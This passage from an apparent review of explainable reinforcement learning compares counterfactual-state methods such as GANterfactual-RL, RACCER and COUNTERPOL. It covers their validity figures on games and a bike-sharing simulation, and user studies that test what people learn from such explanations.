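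Training the generator takes only recorded frames and actions, so it works without access to the agent's hidden layers. Once trained, the generator takes about a hundredth of a second per picture.

Consecutive frames in the recordings are nearly identical, a good agent tends to repeat the same few routes, and it uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made a fifth of the moves random to get more variety, but left out the frames where the move was random. They then removed duplicates and discarded frames until every action was equally common. For one Pac-Man agent, this reduced 400,000 frames to about 41,000.

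### How often the action changes

Huber and colleagues measured validity, the share of generated frames for which the original network does choose the target action. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and took two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues:

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard rewards (eating blue ghosts pays most) | 28% | 59% |
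| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own ship | 17% | 53% |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so a network that chose actions at random would match the target action 20% of the time in Pac-Man and about 17% in Space Invaders. The older method did barely better than that for four of the five agents. The comparison looks fair because Olson co-wrote the newer paper and the researchers used his published code.

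Even the better method failed in 30% to 54% of cases. Someone who sees one of the failed pictures will believe that the agent would turn left if the ghost were gone, but the network does something else.

Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method does badly because its losses deal with the action only inside the encoding and the codes, and no part of the training checks what the agent does when it sees the finished picture. GANterfactual-RL comes closer to checking this, but it uses the discriminator's prediction instead of the agent's choice. Because the discriminator is an imperfect copy of the agent, the generator may learn to draw whatever makes the discriminator predict a′. Some changes may also never reach the agent, because the generator draws in colour but the agent receives a smaller, grey version of the screen, in which a blue ghost could look much like an ordinary one.

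Cleaning the recordings improved the results for the only agent the researchers tested it on, the Pac-Man agent with standard rewards. Without cleaning, validity fell from 59% to 45%, and the share of unchanged pixel values fell from 73% to 50%. But the researchers didn't balance the actions or remove repeated frames in the Space Invaders data, and one of the Space Invaders agents had the highest validity of all. So cleaning can't be the main reason for the differences between agents.

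The test itself may also distort the figures. The agents take four successive frames as input, but the generator draws only one, so Huber and colleagues fed the network four copies of it. As in the earlier frame-stack example, a ghost that was approaching now seems to stand still, which may change the action. They argue that the latest frame usually has the most influence, but they didn't measure the effect of the copying. One could measure it by feeding the network four copies of each real frame and counting how often its action differs from the one it takes with the real history. If copying changed the action for a fifth of real frames, much of the failure rate might be due to the copying rather than the generator.

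A developer can quickly run the network on every generated frame and discard those that don't produce the target action. Some questions then go unanswered, because the generator always gives the same picture for the same frame and target action, so trying again doesn't help. A newer image generator, such as a diffusion model, might produce cleaner pictures, but a convincing picture of the game can still fail to change the action.

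### States the game can reach

A realistic state close to the current one may be unreachable. Suppose the ghost stands still and lies in the same direction as the pill, so that every step changes both distances by one. From (3, 4), the agent can then never reach (4, 3), the closest counterfactual state. If it retreats three times, however, it passes through (4, 5) and (5, 6) to (6, 7), where z is 0.5 and it advances. This reachable state is three times as far from (3, 4) in a straight line as (4, 3) is.

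Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for states of this kind. Their program tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and builds a tree of the states they lead to, exploring the branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It discards every state in which the agent wouldn't choose a′. Among the rest, it picks the one with the lowest total cost, which has three parts:

- R, the number of actions it takes to get there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
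- F, which is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself.
- S, the share of repeated simulations in which the same actions end in a state where the agent doesn't choose a′.

The paper calls F "fidelity", which is unrelated to the agreement between a surrogate and its original. It is there to exclude misleading routes. In the paper's example, an agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, but this agent always prefers the blue one, so the red key is not a good explanation of its behaviour. S matters when chance plays a part, because a path that is clear now may be blocked by the time the agent arrives. (The preprint's formula for estimating S counts successes instead of failures, and would favour unreliable routes if one minimised it. The conference version, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, has it the right way round.)

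The ghost-and-pill agent's probabilities for the three retreats are 0.73, 0.62 and 0.5. Their product is 0.23, so F is 0.77. Every extra action makes this product smaller, so F penalises long routes as well as unlikely ones. RACCER also calculates the probabilities from Q-values with the softmax formula, even for agents that always take the highest-valued action. In the value-based version of the agent, with Q-values of 2 and −1 at (3, 4), a single retreat has an F of 0.05. Doubling all the Q-values would lower F to 0.002 without changing how the agent plays.

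Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back at random and block its line of fire. In the other, it crosses a frozen lake where its moves sometimes fail. These are the results for fully trained DQN agents:

| | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Lake, RACCER |
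|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that got an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Answers that change the action as asked | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, because it visits only states that the simulator produces and discards those that don't change the action. The share of all questions that got a valid answer is a fairer comparison. RACCER still did better on this measure, with 75% against GANterfactual-RL's 58% on the dragon task and 81% against 46% on the lake task, though Gajcin and Dusparic point out that GANterfactual-RL was made for images, not small grids.

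Most of the unanswered questions concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take from the given state. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent never needs to go left. Not counting these cases, RACCER failed to find 43 of 500 answers in the dragon game and 5 of 400 on the lake. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.0125%, but it is 1.25%.) A method that could move the dragon would have answered that the agent would go left if the dragon were on the left. A search limited to what can happen from the current state may never find this answer, even though it is important for understanding the agent.

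The researchers also tested agents trained for only a tenth as long. GANterfactual-RL's validity on the lake fell from 46% to 20%, perhaps because these agents' choices are partly arbitrary, which makes the frames for different actions harder to tell apart. RACCER now produced answers to only 43.5% of the questions on the lake, though the researchers describe its results as comparable to the earlier ones.

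RACCER's answers are mainly about the future. "It will advance after three more retreats" is more useful for learning how to get the agent to advance than for learning why it is retreating now. Between (3, 4) and (6, 7), the ghost and the pill both move away, but the pill's greater distance makes the agent less likely to advance. A user who saw only the two states might think both changes helped.

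### A comparison on bike sharing

Most of these tests used games. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compared four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, reduced to five stations. A PPO agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations, and each state consists of 38 numbers, such as the bikes at each station and the weather. The four methods were GANterfactual-RL, which the researchers adapted to work without images, the original RACCER, and two newer versions of RACCER. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to one. Both replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of 100 action sequences over 24 generations.

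| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | about 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per answer | under a millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Inputs changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible answers | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each method produced an answer for 99 of the 100 states tested. However, any change of action counted, and there are up to 250 possible actions, each a combination of two stations and a number of bikes. Moving four bikes instead of three would therefore count as a different decision, though that would hardly help an operator understand the agent. The study also gives no validity figures, so it's unclear how many of GANterfactual-RL's fast answers were right.

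The plausibility test was fairly easy to pass. For example, it checked that no station held more bikes than it had room for, but not that the total number of bikes stayed the same. GANterfactual-RL still failed it in 18% of cases. Even the original RACCER, which changed the fewest inputs, altered about 12 of the 38 on average. Twelve differences are hard to read as a reason for the action, especially since some, such as the weather, might have changed anyway while the bikes were moving.

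When a network outputs a continuous action, such as a force, almost any change of state will alter it a little, so the user has to specify a range for the new action. For example, under the mountain-car formula from Deproost and colleagues' copy, a stationary car at x = −0.5 gets a push to the left. To get a push to the right of at least 0.5, it would have to be moving right at about 0.029. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* alters the actions instead of the state, so its answers show what the agent could have done better, not what would have led the network to act differently.

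### Changing the policy instead of the state

Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, leave the state alone and look for the smallest change to the policy that would raise or lower its average return to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimises

|J(π) − R_target| + k × KL(π₀, π)

J(π) is the new policy's average return, R_target is the return the user asks for, and KL measures how much the original policy π₀'s action probabilities differ from the new policy's, averaged over states the new policy visits. For example, replacing the −2 in the ghost-and-pill formula with −1 would raise the probability of advancing at (3, 4) from 0.27 to 0.5, and the KL term for that state would be 0.11.

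The program copies the network, then repeatedly plays a few episodes and adjusts the copy's weights slightly until the return is close enough to the target. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the KL term could prevent the copy from reaching the target, so they replace π₀ with the current copy after every ten adjustments, or five in the hardest task. Each stage then stays close to the previous one, but nothing limits how far the copy drifts from the original network in total.

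Starting from a cart-pole agent that scored 500, the search produced copies that scored 56, 246 and 452 on average for targets of 50, 250 and 450. The search stops only when a copy's score is within about 10 points of the target, so these figures show that it finished but don't show whether the changes were small. The paper doesn't measure how far the final copies had moved from the original, but it does report the number of stages. Nearer targets didn't always take fewer stages, although the paper says they did. Starting from an agent that scored 368, the search needed 1,340 stages to reach 250 but only 108 to reach 50.

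The copies are easiest to interpret on video. A two-legged robot walked with its right knee on the ground. The copy with a target of 150 walked upright and faster, while the copy with a target of 50 knelt even lower, dragged itself and sometimes fell. A lunar lander that tended to land near the right-hand flag improved when it descended more evenly and landed further left.

Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL is equivalent to a standard training method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. So when COUNTERPOL improves an agent, it in effect continues the agent's training and stops at a chosen score. The upright robot shows one way to score higher than the original, and another training run might find a different one. It doesn't show what makes the original robot kneel, either in its network or in the states the network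 receives.

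## What people learn from these explanations

Several research groups have shown counterfactual states to people who aren't machine learning experts and tested what they learned. In the best-known study, the pictures helped people find a flawed agent, although later measurements suggest that most such pictures don't make the agent take the action they are supposed to show.

### Finding the agent that can't see its own ship

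Olson and colleagues first checked whether their generated frames looked real. Thirty people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 pictures from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with so few raters this doesn't show that they looked equally real.

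For the main study, the researchers needed an agent with a flaw that people couldn't spot by watching it play. This took several attempts. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. With the enemies hidden, the researchers couldn't train an agent that played well. They settled on hiding the player's ship from the agent. After long training, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one.

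Sixty other people watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning and which of four objects it couldn't see (aliens, bullets, ship or barriers). They then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, each shown beside a counterfactual frame and a picture that highlighted the differences. For every screenshot, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. They then saw a chart of their total ticks for each object and answered the original questions again.

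Half of the participants saw generated frames. The others saw the closest real frames from stored play in which the agent had taken a different action.

| Counterfactual frames | Right agent, after video | Right agent, after explanations | Right agent and flaw, after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real | 63% | 47% | 17% |

After watching the videos, none of the 60 participants had named both the right agent and its flaw. Random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so people evidently didn't expect an agent to be blind to its own ship. With real frames, 17% got both right, barely more than the 12.5% expected from guessing. (One passage in the paper reports that the real frames significantly improved people's answers, but its own counts show a fall, which was not significant.)

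The study had no group that answered the 20 questions without counterfactual frames. But the group with real frames followed the same steps and didn't improve, so the repeated questions and the chart alone can't explain the other group's success.

### Telling three Pac-Man agents apart

Huber and colleagues, who developed *GANterfactual-RL*, set a harder task. Their three Pac-Man agents all worked properly but had learned from different rewards: one went after blue ghosts, one after power pills, and one simply tried to stay alive. For each agent, participants saw five important moments and the action it took. They then chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. An answer earned a point only if it included the right object and no wrong ones. (Choosing Pac-Man himself made no difference, since every agent needs to know where he is.)

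One group saw only the original moments, and two others could also use a slider to turn each picture into a counterfactual one. Out of 3 points, people averaged 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL, which was significantly better than both alternatives. The researchers had expected Olson and colleagues' method to mislead people and tested only whether it did, so the rise from 0.80 to 1.18 is weaker evidence that the method helps.

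The three groups started with 30 people each, but the researchers excluded two from the older method's group and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, leaving 81. One reason for excluding people was that they never looked at the counterfactuals for one of the agents, which couldn't apply to the group that was shown no counterfactuals. This may have left the GANterfactual-RL group with more careful participants. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the group's average would still have been about 1.45 if the seven excluded people had all scored 0.80.

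Participants then had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference to their choices. Choosing well requires knowing both an agent's strategy and how well that strategy serves the goal. The cautious agent survived for 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect an agent that lives longer to score more.

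The counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either. For the first task, people without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 on average on a five-point scale, and those with the older method rated it significantly lower, at 3.20. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about glitches in the pictures.

### Predicting the next action

In their user study of RACCER, the method that searches for counterfactual states the agent can reach, Gajcin and Dusparic asked people to predict what an agent would do next, which neither of the studies above did. They recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants learned about two agents in the dragon game. One tended to walk around walls because chopping them down carried a high penalty, and the other chopped through to finish sooner. For each agent, people studied ten states with the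 action it took, plus one state in which it would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted its action in ten new states without any explanations.

People who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant but is only about one more correct answer in 20. RACCER's counterfactuals had been valid far more often in the researchers' computer tests on this game, so even a large difference in validity may have had little effect on what people learned. Participants could have learned most of what they needed from the agents' ordinary actions and the rules of the game. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it couldn't measure how much they learned this way.

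When asked which agent would keep costs down and which would finish faster, people chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER's explanations and 59% with GANterfactual-RL's, where guessing would have scored 50%. The difference between the two methods was not significant. People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

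### Why pictures that fail can still help

Olson and colleagues told participants that each counterfactual frame showed what the screen would need to look like for the agent to act differently. In the tutorial's example, a self-driving car that was about to turn right would go straight on if a fallen tree blocked the turning. But when Huber and colleagues later tested the validity of such frames on the same two agents, the agents took the requested action less than a fifth of the time, about as often as random choice would produce it.

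Those tests used different pictures from the ones participants saw, and feeding the network copies of a single frame may have changed some actions. For each screenshot, Olson and colleagues had also chosen to ask about the action that required the largest change in the compressed activations. The validity of their 20 frames could therefore be higher or lower than in those tests. Running the two agents on those frames would measure it, but neither paper reports doing so.

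The generated frames could have helped people find the flaw even if most of them failed to change the agent's action. The task was to identify something the agent ignored, and the flawed agent's ship never moved in these frames, although other objects changed. The normal agent's ship sometimes moved. Someone who noticed this could work out the answer without knowing whether any of the frames would change the action.

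The flawed agent's ship stayed still because the method's encoding of the screen leaves out only what would reveal the agent's action. The normal agent's action depends on its ship's position, so the encoding tends to leave that position out, and the generator can move the ship when the user requests another action. The flawed agent can't see its ship, so the encoding can keep the position, and the generator copies it whatever action the user requests. Both results can occur even if the finished frame wouldn't make the agent act differently.

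The same thing can happen with an agent that follows the one-question rule, "advance when the ghost is at least 5 steps away". Suppose the agent is at (3, 4), and a generator meant to show a state where it would advance draws (4, 4). The picture is wrong because the ghost is only 4 steps away, so the agent still retreats. But if the ghost moves in ten such pictures and the pill never does, a viewer can correctly conclude that the agent ignores the pill, though they would be wrong about how far away the ghost has to be.

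In this study, the real frames were probably more accurate about the agent's actions, since the agent had usually chosen the other action in them, but they were worse at showing what it ignored. They differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship, for example, but the ship often appeared in a different place, so participants saw it move.

Huber and colleagues explain the older method's success similarly, and they found in example frames that GANterfactual-RL also leaves the flawed agent's ship where it is. In their Pac-Man task, they also asked people which objects mattered. This may be why people learned from GANterfactual-RL's pictures, even though only about half of such pictures changed the agent's action in the computer tests.

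No study has tested this explanation directly. A study could sort generated frames by whether they change the agent's action, then show each kind to a different group. If the explanation is right, both groups should be about equally good at finding an object the agent ignores, but the group that saw frames that left the action unchanged should be worse at predicting actions.

The pictures can mislead even when people use them only to find objects the agent ignores. A generator learns which things tend to occur with an action, whether or not they affect it. If the pill in the one-question agent's recordings was usually far away whenever the ghost was, the generator might move both, and viewers would wrongly conclude that the pill mattered. An object that stays still in the pictures may also mislead viewers if it hardly ever moved in the recordings, because the generator had little chance to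 learn how the agent responds to it.

### What a study should measure

People can badly misjudge whether an explanation helped them. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants said the explanations were useful, including the group that became less accurate after seeing them. In Huber and colleagues' study, people learned more from counterfactuals but were no more satisfied. *ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that show how different earlier actions could have prevented a failure. These explanations didn't make people significantly better at identifying or correcting failures than explanations they couldn't act on, but people found them more useful and felt more confident.

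In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings show what people like, and that researchers should also measure what an explanation enables people to do. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Counterfactual states seem well suited to the last task, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that such an explanation may give away the answer. Testing people on new states, as Gajcin and Dusparic did, would avoid this.

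Later that year, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) put the second suggestion into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

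| Explanation | Chose the right goal | Own rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often with the description. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right 20.8% of the time. The forecast's result also comes largely from one goal. Only the forecast for the agent whose goal was to lose a life included negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign, and they did so 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing.

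Identifying an agent's goal is a different skill from predicting its actions. Someone may correctly say that an agent is trying to survive and still not know which way it will turn at the next junction. People can also predict actions without understanding the reasons for them, especially when the best move is obvious. Olson and colleagues decided against testing action prediction because an earlier study had found it very difficult. Agents can win in ways that seem strange to humans, so people sometimes predicted their actions worse than chance. But if an explanation is meant to tell people what the agent would do in another state, action prediction is the most direct test of whether it works, even if it is difficult. The correct answers for that test have to come from running the original network.

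Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. Such a group shows how much people can work out from ordinary behaviour and common sense. Without it, a study can show that one explanation is better than another but can't rule out that both are useless or even harmful, as the real frames in Olson and colleagues' study may have been.

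People may also want different counterfactuals from the ones the search algorithms provide. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the counterfactual with the smallest change in only 63.81% of cases. The paper is about automated decisions such as credit applications, where people have to make the changes themselves, so the figure may not apply to agents. Still, it is a reason not to assume the closest state makes the best explanation.

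### Planted flaws and unknown ones

Researchers plant flaws in agents so that they can check people's answers. The method works well for comparing explanations because every group looks for the same flaw. But it gives participants information that a developer with a new agent wouldn't have. Olson and colleagues' participants knew that exactly one of two agents was flawed and that it couldn't see one of four listed objects, and they could compare it with the normal one. A developer may have only one agent and not know whether anything is wrong with it.

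The study therefore couldn't measure how often people would wrongly judge a healthy agent to be flawed. Suppose one agent in ten is flawed, and people using an explanation detect 90% of the flawed agents but also suspect 30% of the healthy ones. (The one-in-ten and 30% figures are invented.) Out of 100 agents, they would flag 9 flawed ones and 27 healthy ones, so three quarters of their suspicions would be wrong. To measure false alarms, a study would have to include some pairs in which both agents are healthy, without telling participants which pairs those are.

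Pictures that show what an agent ignores probably make blindness to an object the easiest flaw to find. If the agent could see its ship but moved it towards bullets, the ship would still move in the pictures, as it does for an agent without this flaw. People would have to notice which way the ship moved and for which action, and pictures that don't lead the agent to take the stated action could easily mislead them.

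Evidence from outside reinforcement learning also suggests caution. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading signals in their data. They tested three kinds of explanation, none of them counterfactual, and found them ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially when it was a hard-to-see signal such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a misleading signal that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown misleading signals.

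An agent's most worrying unknown flaws may come from its training environment. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run right because the coin was always at the end wall. A generator trained on recordings from those levels would have no examples of a coin anywhere else, so it would be unlikely to produce an image that could expose the flaw. A developer could find the flaw by moving the coin and running the agent, but would first have to suspect that the coin's position mattered.
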